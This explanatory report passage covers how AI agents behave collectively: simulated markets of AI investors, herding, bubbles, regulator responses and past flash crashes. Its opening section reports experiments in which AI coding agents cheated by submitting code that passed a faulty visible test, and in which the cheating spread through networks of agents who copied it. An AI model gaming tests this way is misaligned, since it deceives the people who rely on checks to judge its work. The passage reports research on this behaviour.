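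| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

*Share of agents that cheated.*

The first cheat accounted for most of the effect, so keeping cheats to a small share of the record would help little. The 44% in the top row probably reflects a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In a separate comparison of agents with no teammates' work to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions included that sentence, and 4 of 68 cheated without it.

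Cheating spread even though an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 also cheated. Agents may have taken an accepted cheat as permission, but even a rejected cheat let them see code that passed the test.

#### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one agent's cheating could spread. Each agent saw its six neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels. In each network, one planted agent always cheated, 64 others always submitted honest code, and the remaining 191 were free to choose. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

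On the first of two problems, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. It was still rising when the experiment ended, so its eventual level is unknown. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

The planted cheater can't have caused all of this cheating, because about 21 of the 191 free agents (11%) cheated and only six agents in each network could have seen the planted cheat by then. Many of the others may have cheated because they saw honest neighbours fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates' honest code fail, and almost none did when the record was empty.

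The spread also depended on the task and the model. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though each network again had a planted cheater. Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested outside the networks, reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. That may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All the networks used a single model, so they can't show how many agents running a more honest model it would take to stop the spread.

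Warnings worked best when they came early. After one warning in the team chat, 82% of agents copied a cheat that the system had already accepted, compared with 20% for a cheat that had no label.

### Newer models and missing people

Several of these results come from small or old models. Johnson's agents used models with at most 410 million parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). Johnson argues that models this small are realistic for devices that must work without an internet connection. The models in *Indirect tipping* had up to 32 billion parameters. Vaid's models were recent, so their age can't explain the cheating.

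Newer models do better in some games. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat a standard game-theory benchmark in nearly all the two-player games, while several open models struggled most when players had to make different choices from each other. Testing the two stronger models in larger teams was too expensive. Success in pairs may not carry over to larger groups, since groups of 16 agents built on the newer GPT-6 Luna still moved together from server to server.

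In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested larger populations, with 720 agents at a time choosing songs from a list of 48, reading the lyrics and deciding which to recommend. Some populations could see how many recommendations each song already had. Seeing these counts shifted the agents' choices away from their independent recommendations, on average about nine times as far as in a well-known experiment with people. When the list also put popular songs first, the shift was about four times as large as in people. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level with the ranked list. The comparison is rough, because people in the earlier experiment listened to different songs and downloaded the ones they liked.

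The absence of people from these simulations may matter more than the age of the models. Suppose 3% of a population is committed to a new convention, which is enough to convert a population of agents but not one of people. If agents make up 30% of a mixed population and meet everyone at random, 70% of their partners are people who keep using the old convention, and the agents may never switch. If agents deal mostly with one another, they could switch first and form a block larger than the 25% that overturned conventions in human groups. But most of these agents would not be committed to the new convention, so people might still switch them back to the old one.

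## Simulated financial markets with AI investors

When AI agents invest, their trades change the prices that every other investor sees, so one group's selling can prompt another's. No data exist yet on large-scale investing by AI agents, so researchers study this feedback in simulated markets, where they can give agents any share of the money. These markets contain no human traders and, at most, use a formula or a set of random traders to represent everyone else.

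### Advisers that sell on the same day

Saurabh Kohli modelled a market in which AI agents manage many clients' savings. The agents follow fixed rules, but the model bases the similarity of their opinions on measurements of real language models. Each simulated day has four steps:

1. Every agent forms an opinion of 20 large US stocks. One part of it is common to all AI providers, another to the agent's own provider, and a third is specific to the client.
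2. If the client talks to the agent that day, the agent adjusts its plan for the client's holdings to fit this opinion. Clients talk to their agents more often after a big market move.
3. The agent checks the client's risk. Half of the agents hold less in stocks when prices have recently swung more than a set amount, and 30% halve their holdings when the client's portfolio has fallen more than 15% from its peak.
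4. The agents trade immediately, and their combined buying or selling moves prices.

All other price movements come from real returns between 1990 and 2022, so Kohli can isolate the agents' effect. The main measure is how far agents push the market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases. This tail loss is 0.62% when agents manage 1% of the market, 1.41% when they manage 5%, and 2.16% when they manage 15%. It grows roughly with the square root of the agents' share, so doubling the share raises the loss by a little under 40%. Kohli found no critical share in this range.

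Ordinary volatility would not reveal the danger. It was 19.5% a year without agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market.

Kohli also replayed past crashes with agents added. In the 2020 crash, the 20 stocks fell by 39.7% from their peak. With agents managing 10% of the market, the stocks fell by a further 8.6 percentage points. But in 2008, agents made the final low about 1.5 points shallower, because they sold early and began buying again before the market reached the bottom. The agents did the most damage in fast crashes, when they all cut risk within days.

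The speed of the agents mattered as well as their share. Kohli compared them with an older kind of automated adviser that held the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates. Daily checks and immediate trading made the tail loss about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large. Other changes to the agents had very different effects:

| Change | Effect on tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers instead of one dominant one | 0% |
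| More personalised opinions | +6% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on agents' trading when their total gets large | −35% |
| Risk rules with different settings | −52% |
| The last three changes together | −63% |

*Agents manage 5% of the market.*

The best remedy depended on which risk rule the agents followed. When every agent reduced its holdings in volatile markets, varying the settings cut the tail loss by 65%, and slower trading cut it by 19%. When every agent instead sold after a large loss, slower trading cut it by 34%, and varying the settings had no clear effect.

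### How far the assumptions produce the result

The square-root curve comes mostly from an assumption about prices. In Kohli's model, the price moves with the square root of the agents' outstanding sales, so selling four times as much moves it only twice as far. If sales grow in proportion to the agents' share, the tail loss must grow roughly with the square root of that share. Kohli also tested a market in which the price moved in direct proportion to sales and every agent had a risk rule. In that market, raising the agents' share from 5% to 20% more than tripled the tail loss, from 3.1% to 10.5%, whereas it would have doubled under the square-root curve.

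In theory, a fall in prices could also continue without end once the agents' share reaches a critical level. Suppose a 1% fall makes agents sell enough to push prices down by another *k*%. That second fall causes a third, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − *k*) times the original fall. The total is twice the original when *k* is 0.5 and 20 times when *k* is 0.95. If *k* reaches 1, the fall never stops. Since *k* rises in direct proportion to the agents' share, the critical share is the one at which *k* would reach 1. In Kohli's test, however, *k* reached only about 0.06.

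A collapse is still possible if other investors withdraw when prices become volatile. In one variation, Kohli let market stress increase the effect of each sale by up to three times. One of three simulated markets then collapsed, although agents managed only 5% of it. The main finding that there is no critical share of agents therefore depends on enough buyers staying in the market.

The finding about AI providers is also limited, because agents' opinions in the model are mostly about which stocks to prefer. A shared opinion therefore moves money from one stock to another and hardly affects the market as a whole. A shared error about every stock can move the whole market. Kohli gave some agents five days of false bad news. The market fell by about 1.05% when the news reached only the clients of a provider with 80% of agents, and by 0.19% when it reached only those of a provider with 10%.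 Using many providers limits the damage from a failure at one of them, but it does not address synchronised risk rules.

The benefit of making the automation less synchronised is more robust. Across 14 variations of the model, the three changes together cut the tail loss by 59 to 70%. But in every variation, the agents started with risk rules built on the same formula, so there was a lot of synchrony to remove. The benefit would be smaller if real services already use different rules or trade at different speeds.

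### When capable models share a mistake

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* tested whether capable language models trade alike. Seven models each decided what to trade in 64 situations. The researchers removed the part of each decision that the gap between price and value could explain, then compared the remainders. These were more similar between more capable models, while sharing a developer made no clear difference. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent observations. Kohli's model takes its baseline figure for agreement between providers from this study, so the two are not independent evidence.

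The researchers then simulated a market for one asset, whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Copies of one language model gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Each agent saw the price and an imperfect estimate of the true value. For all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as the agents' share rose from 0 to 100%.

Misinformation reversed this result. In another version, every agent also read eight comments each round claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30% too high, and pricing errors increased with the agents' share of traders. When all the traders were agents, the errors were five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

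Better individual models can make the whole market riskier, which the researchers call the capability paradox. In both versions the agents acted alike, which corrected prices quickly when their information was right and distorted prices when it was wrong. A rising share of agents can therefore reduce risk on most days but increase it during a false rumour.

Both versions are extreme, though. Random traders know nothing about an asset's value, so almost anyone who could see an estimate of it would trade better. The false comments reached every agent in every round, and the market had no informed people to bet against them. Because each market used copies of a single model, the experiment didn't test whether several capable models from different companies would behave similarly enough to make a market riskier.

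### Two kinds of AI investor in the same fund

The type of AI can matter even when agents are the only investors making decisions. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, simulated a fund with 50 investors. Thirty of them could either withdraw 1 unit of money immediately or wait. To pay out 1 unit, the fund had to sell assets worth 1.25, so each withdrawal left less for those who stayed. If *W* investors withdrew, each one who waited received

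2*θ*(50 − 1.25*W*)/(50 − *W*)

where *θ* is the strength of the fund's prospects, from 0 to 1. At *θ* = 0.6, someone who waits receives 1.20 if nobody else withdraws but only 0.79 if the other 29 do. Fear of a rush to withdraw can therefore cause one. When *θ* is below 0.5, everybody should withdraw, and when it is above about 0.77, everybody should stay. In between, either outcome can sustain itself.

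Anand and colleagues filled the 30 places with either language-model agents or programs that use Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a running estimate of what each action earns and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. These programs all switched from withdrawing to staying when *θ* reached about 0.56. The language-model agents, built on DeepSeek's R1, split in the middle range despite having identical instructions. Some expected the rest to stay, while others expected the rest to leave or avoided the worst case.

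The next experiment added the risk of default. The fund paid the full return with probability *θ* and otherwise paid nothing, which left the average payoff unchanged. The language-model agents behaved as before. The Q-learning programs kept withdrawing until *θ* was around 0.85, well into the range where staying was better whatever the others did.

The programs had given too much weight to unlucky runs of defaults. When *θ* is 0.8 and nobody withdraws, staying earns 1.6 on average. Each default cuts a program's estimate of that figure by 10%, so five in a row would bring it down to 0.94, below the guaranteed 1 from withdrawing. The program then withdraws except in random trials, which become rarer over time, so it may never correct its estimate. Such runs are likely over 500,000 rounds of training.

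The agents' share was the same for both kinds of AI, so it would not have helped predict these withdrawals. The study didn't mix the two kinds or include people, so it can't show how large a share of either kind a real fund could absorb.

In another version, each investor received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of *θ*. The language-model agents now all reasoned in the same way, but because their estimates differed, 14 stayed and 16 withdrew at *θ* = 0.55.

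### Copying others or reacting to the same news

Investors herd when they ignore their private information and copy what they see other investors do. Agents can also trade in the same direction without watching one another, because they respond in the same way to the same news. People debating whether AI investors herd often don't distinguish between the two.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested herding in the strict sense. They repeated an experiment first run with 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the people with four language models. An asset was worth either 0 or 100. Traders acted one at a time, and each could see earlier trades, the current price and a private hint that was right 70% of the time. Copying others was never profitable in the first version of the experiment, but it sometimes was in the second because prices adjusted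 more slowly to trades.

| | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Followed their own hint, first version | 46% | 61% |
| Followed their own hint, second version | 51% | 97% |
| Made the same trade whatever the hint, first version | 19% | 9% |
| Made the same trade whatever the hint, second version | 12% | 0% |

*The remaining decisions mostly involved not trading on one or both hints.*

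When the models ignored their hints, they always traded against the crowd, but this was partly due to poor reasoning. In one case, the price had fallen from 50 to about 16 after four sales, which suggested that other traders had received unfavorable hints. An agent considering an unfavorable hint calculated that the asset was worth 30 and bought it. It had used only the accuracy of its hint and ignored the evidence from the earlier sales.

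Instructions could make the models herd. When Hansen and Lee told them when copying would be profitable, they herded in 47% of decisions in the second version, and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units. Telling a model to act as a professional trader who maximises profits had little effect. A real firm can't know in advance when copying will be profitable, but it might train its agents to recognise such moments. The four models are old, and newer ones may learn more from other traders' trades.

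The result is reassuring only if agents have different information. If they all follow one report that is right 70% of the time, they will all be wrong together the other 30%, even without herding.

Shared training can have a similar effect. Hansen and Lee changed the colours of the hints so that red meant good news and green meant bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then bought on bad news and sold on good news every time, even though its instructions explained the colours. A market full of its copies would have moved in the wrong direction even if no agent had imitated another. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not make this mistake.

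### Markets that mix different models

Investors can also follow a trend, which means buying because the price has been rising. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied this in markets of six agents that forecast the price of an asset for 50 rounds. Each round, the price was

(average forecast + 3)/1.05

The 3 is the asset's dividend and the 1.05 reflects a 5% interest rate. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the asset's true value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so a shared optimistic forecast nearly comes true. In an earlier experiment, five of six groups of people produced bubbles.

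Among 15 language models tested in groups of identical agents, four always produced bubbles and a fifth did so in 40% of runs. The other ten never did. Three of those ten, all among the more advanced models, kept the price at or very near 60.

Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market. Only two of them produced bubbles on their own, but the mixed market produced bubbles in 26 of 50 runs. In six of those, prices were fairly calm for the first 25 rounds. In some runs the price rose well above 650. It could not have done so if the two most stable models had kept forecasting 60, so they must have changed their behaviour.

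One experiment put an advanced model in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, which always produced bubbles when it traded only with copies of itself. Both advanced models tested began by forecasting 60, then started following the trend. Gemini 3 Flash predicted what the other agents would forecast and earned more than they did, and bubbles grew and burst faster than in a market of six Qwen agents. GPT-5 Mini adapted more cautiously, earned less and made bubbles grow more slowly. The two models had opposite effects on volatility, even though each was one of six agents in its market.

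Mixing models can therefore prevent some bubbles if other models join a group of bubble-prone agents, or cause bubbles if bubble-prone agents join a stable group. The study tested only one market of six different models, so the 52% figure is weak evidence about other combinations. Gemini 3 Flash and some other models also recognised the original experiment, which may have helped them exploit agents that didn't.

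These results explain much of the disagreement about AI investors. Agents mostly refused to copy other traders in Hansen and Lee's study, but in the mixed markets, agents that had been steady on their own chased rising prices. A model could do both, because following past prices is different from abandoning private information to copy a trade.

Studies disagree about how often language models follow trends. In some earlier experiments, the models kept prices close to value, but *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that language-model traders systematically reproduce the habits of human investors, with measurable effects on market stability. It also finds that instructions can change those habits, so part of the disagreement may come from differences between models and prompts, as it did among the 15 models that Saxena and colleagues tested.

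*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), a mainly theoretical study, concludes that systemic risk from AI is a concern only in markets that combine high adoption, very similar agents and strong feedback. It also concludes that AI can make prices more accurate and trading cheaper when adoption is moderate or agents differ enough.

### The Bank of England's tests and possible safeguards

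The Bank of England is using research of this kind to decide whether markets need new protections. In a June 2026 speech, deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that AI agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all respond the same way to similar prompts (The Business Times, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, 2026). The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to study whether AI agents herd, according to the Hong Kong news report *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (信報財經新聞).

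The same project covers possible responses, including circuit breakers and kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a crash. By October, the Bank was also considering stress tests of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). These tests estimate how well firms or markets would cope with a hypothetical shock.

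Concerns about AI trading agents now extend beyond herding. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in November that these agents could also collude or threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). The committee's assessment that month covered agents that respond to similar information and agents that interact across institutions, according to *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026).

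The simulations suggest that a daily limit on price falls would help only partly. Kohli's model already prevents agents from pushing the market down further once it has fallen 7% in a day, yet the agents still deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points. Selling over several days can do a lot of damage without reaching a daily limit. Kohli's cap on agents' trading acts earlier, but on its own it took effect on about 15% of days. When agents also used different risk settings and traded more slowly, the cap took effect on 0.7% of days.

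A kill switch has a different weakness. It would stop agents that are buying as well as those that are selling. In the capability-paradox market, agents with accurate information pulled the price back towards its true value, so switching them off would have kept the price wrong for longer. Officials would have to judge within minutes whether the agents or the other traders were wrong.

Regulators would also need better information about the agents. Anand and colleagues recommend that regulators record the types of AI that investors use. Kohli proposes an index based on the agents' total trading, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices. Across 240 simulated markets with different settings, this index explained 56% of the variation in later tail losses. The agents' share alone explained 23%, and the concentration of AI providers explained none. All 240 markets used the same basic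 model, so the index still needs testing on real trades. Companies could supply the necessary totals without revealing any client's trades.

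## Flash crashes in markets where programs do much of the trading

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares dropped nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. No piece of news could explain such a fast fall and recovery, which became the best-known flash event. Unlike the simulated markets, these episodes involved real money and real people, but the trading programs were much simpler than today's language-model agents.

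Most large exchanges keep an order book, a list of open offers to buy and sell. Suppose buyers want 50 units at 99.75, another 50 at 99.50, and so on down in steps of 0.25. Someone who sells 120 units at once uses up the first two offers and part of the third, so the last units go for 99.25. If buyers have already canceled half of what they offered to buy at each price, the last units of the same sale go for 98.75.

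The quantity of orders waiting in the order book is the market's depth, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices is its spread. A market is liquid if people can trade a lot quickly without moving the price much. Much of that liquidity comes from high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. They can cancel their offers at any time, and in many electronic markets nobody is required to keep offering to trade.

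### How much of the trading programs do

Programs took over much of the trading in these markets within about a decade. Until 1992, only designated dealers could use the platforms on which dealers in US government bonds traded with one another. Electronic platforms followed in the early 2000s, and principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and often at high speed, gained access in the middle of that decade. By October 2014, these firms did more than half of the trading, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a joint report with four other US agencies. They also sent about 80% of the messages that place, change or cancel orders. Banks use trading programs too, so neither figure covers all automated trading.

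The share of trading done by programs depends heavily on how it is defined. Alain Chaboud and colleagues found almost no trading by programs on the EBS currency platform at the start of 2003. By the end of 2007, a program was on at least one side of about 60% of trades between the euro and the dollar. If programs and people were matched at random, programs would have made only about 37% of all purchases and sales, because many of those trades would also have had a person on the other side.

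Later figures for currencies are higher but harder to compare. Zawya's *Speedier FX markets offer muddier signals* reported that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) put algorithms' share of orders on EBS at about 70%. The Full FX's *A More Electronic FX Market?* reported that in the BIS survey for 2025, electronic trading made up 59% of all currency turnover, the same as in 2022, and 71% of trades for immediate exchange. Electronic trading includes trades that people make by clicking a button on a screen, as well as trades made by programs.

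### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published their account of the crash in September 2010. According to the account, a mutual fund company wanted to protect itself against falling share prices by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

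| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The fund's program begins selling. |
| 2:32–2:41 | High-frequency traders and others buy. The high-frequency traders build up holdings of about 3,300 contracts. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts, and the price falls by about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. |
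| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the morning's depth. The exchange pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to recover. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price. |

In the 14 seconds before the pause, fast traders traded about 27,000 contracts, or about 135 for each one they added to their holdings. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato, in which programs rapidly passed on contracts they didn't want to keep. This raised trading volume, which the fund's program used to decide how much to sell. At its rate of 9 per cent of volume, 27,000 contracts would call for sales of about 2,400, more than twice what the remaining offers to buy could absorb.

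The order book was nearly empty by then. Duffy (2010), who headed the exchange's parent company, CME Group, told the US Senate that the price fell 12.75 index points in about half a second when several participants sold 1,100 contracts. The price dropped more than 1% on sales worth roughly $55 million, on a day when several million contracts changed hands.

The futures market recovered before many individual shares did. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40. Many of these trades came from stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. Some were matched with token offers to buy, at prices as low as a penny, that dealers had posted without expecting anyone to accept.

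### The dispute over the fund's sale

CME Group (2010) objected to the blame placed on the fund. It pointed out that the fund made less than 5% of all sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and did more than half of its selling while the price was rising again. CME Group runs the market where the fund sold, so it wasn't neutral, but its figures don't contradict the official ones. The regulators counted about 35,000 of the fund's 75,000 contracts as sold before the pause, which leaves about 40,000, or 53%, for the recovery.

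The program's use of the previous minute's volume may explain why its share was below 9% when trading was fastest. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the previous minute's volume is 4.5% of the current minute's. This delay weakened the feedback from the fast traders' hot-potato trading but didn't remove it.

However, the fund's small share of sales doesn't show that its effect was small. Trading volume counts every trade between programs, so it can be huge even when few people want to hold the contract. The better comparison is between what the fund sold and what buyers were willing to keep. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade by account. They found that intermediaries, the accounts that bought and sold all day without holding much, never held more than 6,000 contracts in total. In the minutes before the crash, longer-term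 investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors bought.

Researchers also disagree about how the fund sold. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program only posted offers and waited for buyers, and so never used up the offers to buy. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that about half of the program's orders were the kind that trade immediately. Another explanation, which depends less on the fund, comes from Easley and colleagues, who found signs that market makers had faced unusually risky orders for hours beforehand. The fund's sale and these earlier orders could both have contributed to the crash, since a large sale does more damage when market makers are already nervous.

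### What the fast traders did and didn't cause

Kirilenko and colleagues classified the 16 most active intermediaries as High Frequency Traders and the slower ones as Market Makers. The 16 accounts were about 0.1% of all accounts but did 34% of the trading on the three days before the crash. On 6 May their share fell to 29%, but they traded more contracts than usual because total volume had more than doubled.

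The researchers then compared each group's purchases and sales in each second with price changes in that second and the previous 20. On the earlier days, fast traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, while the slower market makers did the opposite. During the crash, the market makers' pattern changed while the fast traders' stayed the same.

The fast traders' unchanged trading pattern makes it unlikely that their programs malfunctioned or switched to special crash behaviour. They could still have done harm, because selling 2,000 contracts to shed unwanted holdings barely moves the price in a deep market but can move it a lot when few offers to buy remain. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the study, concluded that fast traders didn't trigger the crash but made it worse. The published version puts more weight on their unchanged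 pattern. Both descriptions fit the data, because the same trading rule can have a much larger effect when market conditions change.

The fast traders also lacked the capacity to prevent the fall. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they couldn't have absorbed a gap of 30,000 even if none of them had sold. Most of those contracts went to other traders, many of whom probably sold shares at the same time as a hedge. Such trades spread a fall in the futures market to the share market.

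### Three other episodes

Similar disruptions have happened at very different speeds, and often without a known automated share.

| Episode | Known automated share | Trigger | Main amplifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative funds, August 2007 | Unknown | Probably a forced sale by one large fund or trading desk | Similar holdings, borrowed money, withdrawal of market makers |
| US share futures, 6 May 2010 | 29% of the day's volume from 16 fast accounts | A large automated sale, though this is disputed | Fast resale, disappearing offers to buy |
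| US government bonds, 15 October 2014 | 62–74% of volume in ten-year bonds from principal trading firms during the event | None found | Shallow order book, programs trading with the price |
| Sterling, 7 October 2016 | Unknown for that night | Many sales at a quiet hour | Dealers' withdrawal, options hedging, stop-loss orders |

#### Similar funds in August 2007

Quantitative funds choose investments by statistical rules. Many of them held much the same portfolio in 2007, buying shares that their rules favoured and betting against others. In the week of 6 August, several of them made unprecedented losses. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) argues that one or more large portfolios had to be sold quickly, perhaps to meet a lender's demand for cash, and that the sales moved prices against everyone with similar holdings.

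Borrowing makes this kind of loss spread. Suppose a fund has $1 of its own money for every $8 of investments. If the investments fall by 1%, to $7.92, the fund's own money falls to $0.92. To restore the original ratio, it has to sell about 7% of its investments, bringing them down to $7.36. Those sales push down prices for other funds with the same investments.

Losses can spread without very fast trading. In a later study, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) traced one wave of selling to 45 minutes on 1 August and a longer one to 6 August, from the morning until 1 pm. They also concluded that on 8 August firms began withdrawing the money they used for market making. People had hours or days to intervene, but the losses still spread because the funds were similar. The evidence comes largely from simulating the kind of strategy these funds used, so the first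 seller's identity and motive remain a hypothesis.

#### Government bonds in October 2014

On 15 October 2014, weak US retail sales figures came out at 8:30 am, and investors began buying government bonds. Between 9:33 and 9:45, with no further news, the yield on ten-year bonds dropped by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded. (A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so prices spiked.) The yield's range for the whole day was 0.37 points. Since 1998, it had moved further within a day only three times, each after a major policy announcement.

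The US agencies found no single cause and no unusually large trade that could have started the jump, but market depth had fallen a lot in the hour before it. Principal trading firms kept their buying and selling prices close together but offered to trade smaller quantities, while banks widened their spreads and sometimes stopped offering bonds for sale. As the price rose, the trading firms' share of volume in ten-year bonds reached 73.5%.

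Some of these firms' programs kept selling to buyers, which supplied liquidity, while others bought aggressively and pushed the price up. The agencies found that this buying mostly added to the programs' existing positions rather than offsetting risks from earlier sales. As a group, the firms ended up holding about as much as before. During the rise, the same firm was on both sides of almost 15% of trades in ten-year bonds, compared with about 6% on ordinary days, perhaps because firms ran several programs at once.

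The price stopped rising and began to fall at around 9:39, just as some large sell orders came into view. Traders on the futures exchange could see only the ten nearest price levels on each side, and the price had risen enough to bring these orders within that range. Most of them were never filled, because the price didn't rise far enough. Their appearance may still have changed what other traders and their programs did, though the timing could also be a coincidence.

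#### Sterling in October 2016

Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar, most of it in under a minute, and soon recovered much of the loss. In *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace (2018) tracked the order book on one trading platform. A minute before the fall, orders at the ten best price levels on each side totalled about £60 million. Seventeen seconds into the fall, almost no offers to buy pounds remained.

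Noss and colleagues estimated from past trading that the recorded sell orders should have moved the price by between 1 and 2.9%. The pound's first drop, of 1.8%, fits that range, but the rest of the fall doesn't, so something other than the volume of sales must have deepened it.

People and banks withdrew from the market, as well as programs. *Flash Crash in an OTC Market* (Schroeder, Allan and colleagues, 2018) studied contracts to exchange pounds and dollars at a later date. During the crash, dealers' trading volume fell to less than 1% of normal, and the cost of buying and then selling rose about 60-fold. Dealers usually pass on the risks they take from clients by trading with one another, but those trades fell from 61% of all transactions in normal times to 2% in the crash. Hedge funds, asset managers and other financial firms traded in the dealers' place, but at worse prices.

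Schroeder and colleagues also found that trouble in either this market or the market for immediate exchange made trouble in the other worse. Dealers in each market use the other's prices as a guide, so when prices in one become unreliable, dealers in the other become more cautious too.

BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) attributes the crash to a combination of causes, including the time of day, stop-loss orders and sales by firms protecting themselves against losses on options. It also found that the staff on duty were less experienced and knew less about which algorithms suited the conditions. Their presence was a weak safeguard because they didn't know when to switch a program off.

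### Thousands of crashes too fast to see

Small flash events may be common, even though large ones are rare. In 2013, Neil Johnson and colleagues reported 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in US share prices between 2006 and early 2011, or about 14 per trading day across the whole market. In each, the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row, changing by more than 0.8% in total within 1.5 seconds. Johnson and colleagues saw these jumps as evidence for an all-machine market. Cartlidge and Cliff looked for such a market in the laboratory but found only a gradual change in who traded with whom.

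Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon offered a simpler explanation for many of the jumps. US shares trade on several exchanges at once, and an exchange that receives a sweep order fills it immediately without checking for better prices elsewhere. A large sweep order can use up ten levels of an order book in milliseconds, so the price falls ten times in a row and then recovers when other offers arrive. A single order can therefore cause a jump without many programs reacting to each other, and researchers can't distinguish the two causes from price data alone.

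Account-level data can show which traders drove a flash event. Schroeder and colleagues summarise a UK regulator's study of small flash events in the shares of 350 large British companies. Large investment banks mostly drove the extreme moves by trading aggressively in the same direction as the price. High-frequency traders at first traded against the move, which slowed it, and then joined in and made it worse. Interaction between programs therefore seems to have contributed to some of these events, but the speed of an event alone doesn't prove that it did.

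### Better ordinary days and worse rare ones

There is good evidence that trading programs help markets on ordinary days. In 2011, Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld studied the New York Stock Exchange's 2003 switch to updating its published prices automatically, which made trading by programs easier. The exchange introduced the change for different shares at different times, so they could compare shares with and without it. More trading by programs narrowed the spreads of large companies' shares and made their published prices more informative. The benefits for smaller companies were less clear.

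Chaboud and colleagues found improvements in currency markets as well. When programs did more of the trading, there were fewer chances to make a risk-free profit by exchanging three currencies in a circle, a sign that prices had become more consistent. The programs' trades were more alike than people's, but the researchers found no evidence that they made exchange rates more volatile. Similar trades can be harmless if they move a price to its correct level and then stop.

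These results are consistent with the flash events. A firm that holds only a few thousand contracts, and only for seconds, takes little risk, so it can charge a small spread. That helps an ordinary investor who wants to sell ten contracts. But someone who needs to sell 75,000 has to find buyers with enough money to hold them, and the spread can be narrow even when there are too few such buyers.

The usual measures can also fail to show the problem. 15 October 2014 was one of the strangest days in the futures market's history, but spreads alone would hardly have shown it. Depth collapsed, yet the average spread was 1.2 price steps, compared with 1.05 on calm days.

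Markets can similarly become less volatile on average while suffering rare, severe crashes. Suppose a share price typically moves by 1% a day. If programs reduce this to 0.9% on 249 trading days but cause a 6% move on the 250th, the sum of squared daily moves, a common measure of a year's volatility, still falls by 5%. After 2014, the US agencies asked whether markets might have become more liquid on average but more prone to rare, severe volatility. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?* also distinguishes the mostly benign role of fast traders from their effect in a nervous market. The trade-off is plausible, but no study has compared otherwise identical markets for long enough to measure it.

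### Whether pauses help

The circuit breaker that paused trading in the E-mini on 6 May 2010 acts before a trade happens. If a chain of stop-loss orders would move the price more than 6 index points in either direction, the exchange stops matching buyers with sellers. Traders can still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the price at which trading restarts.

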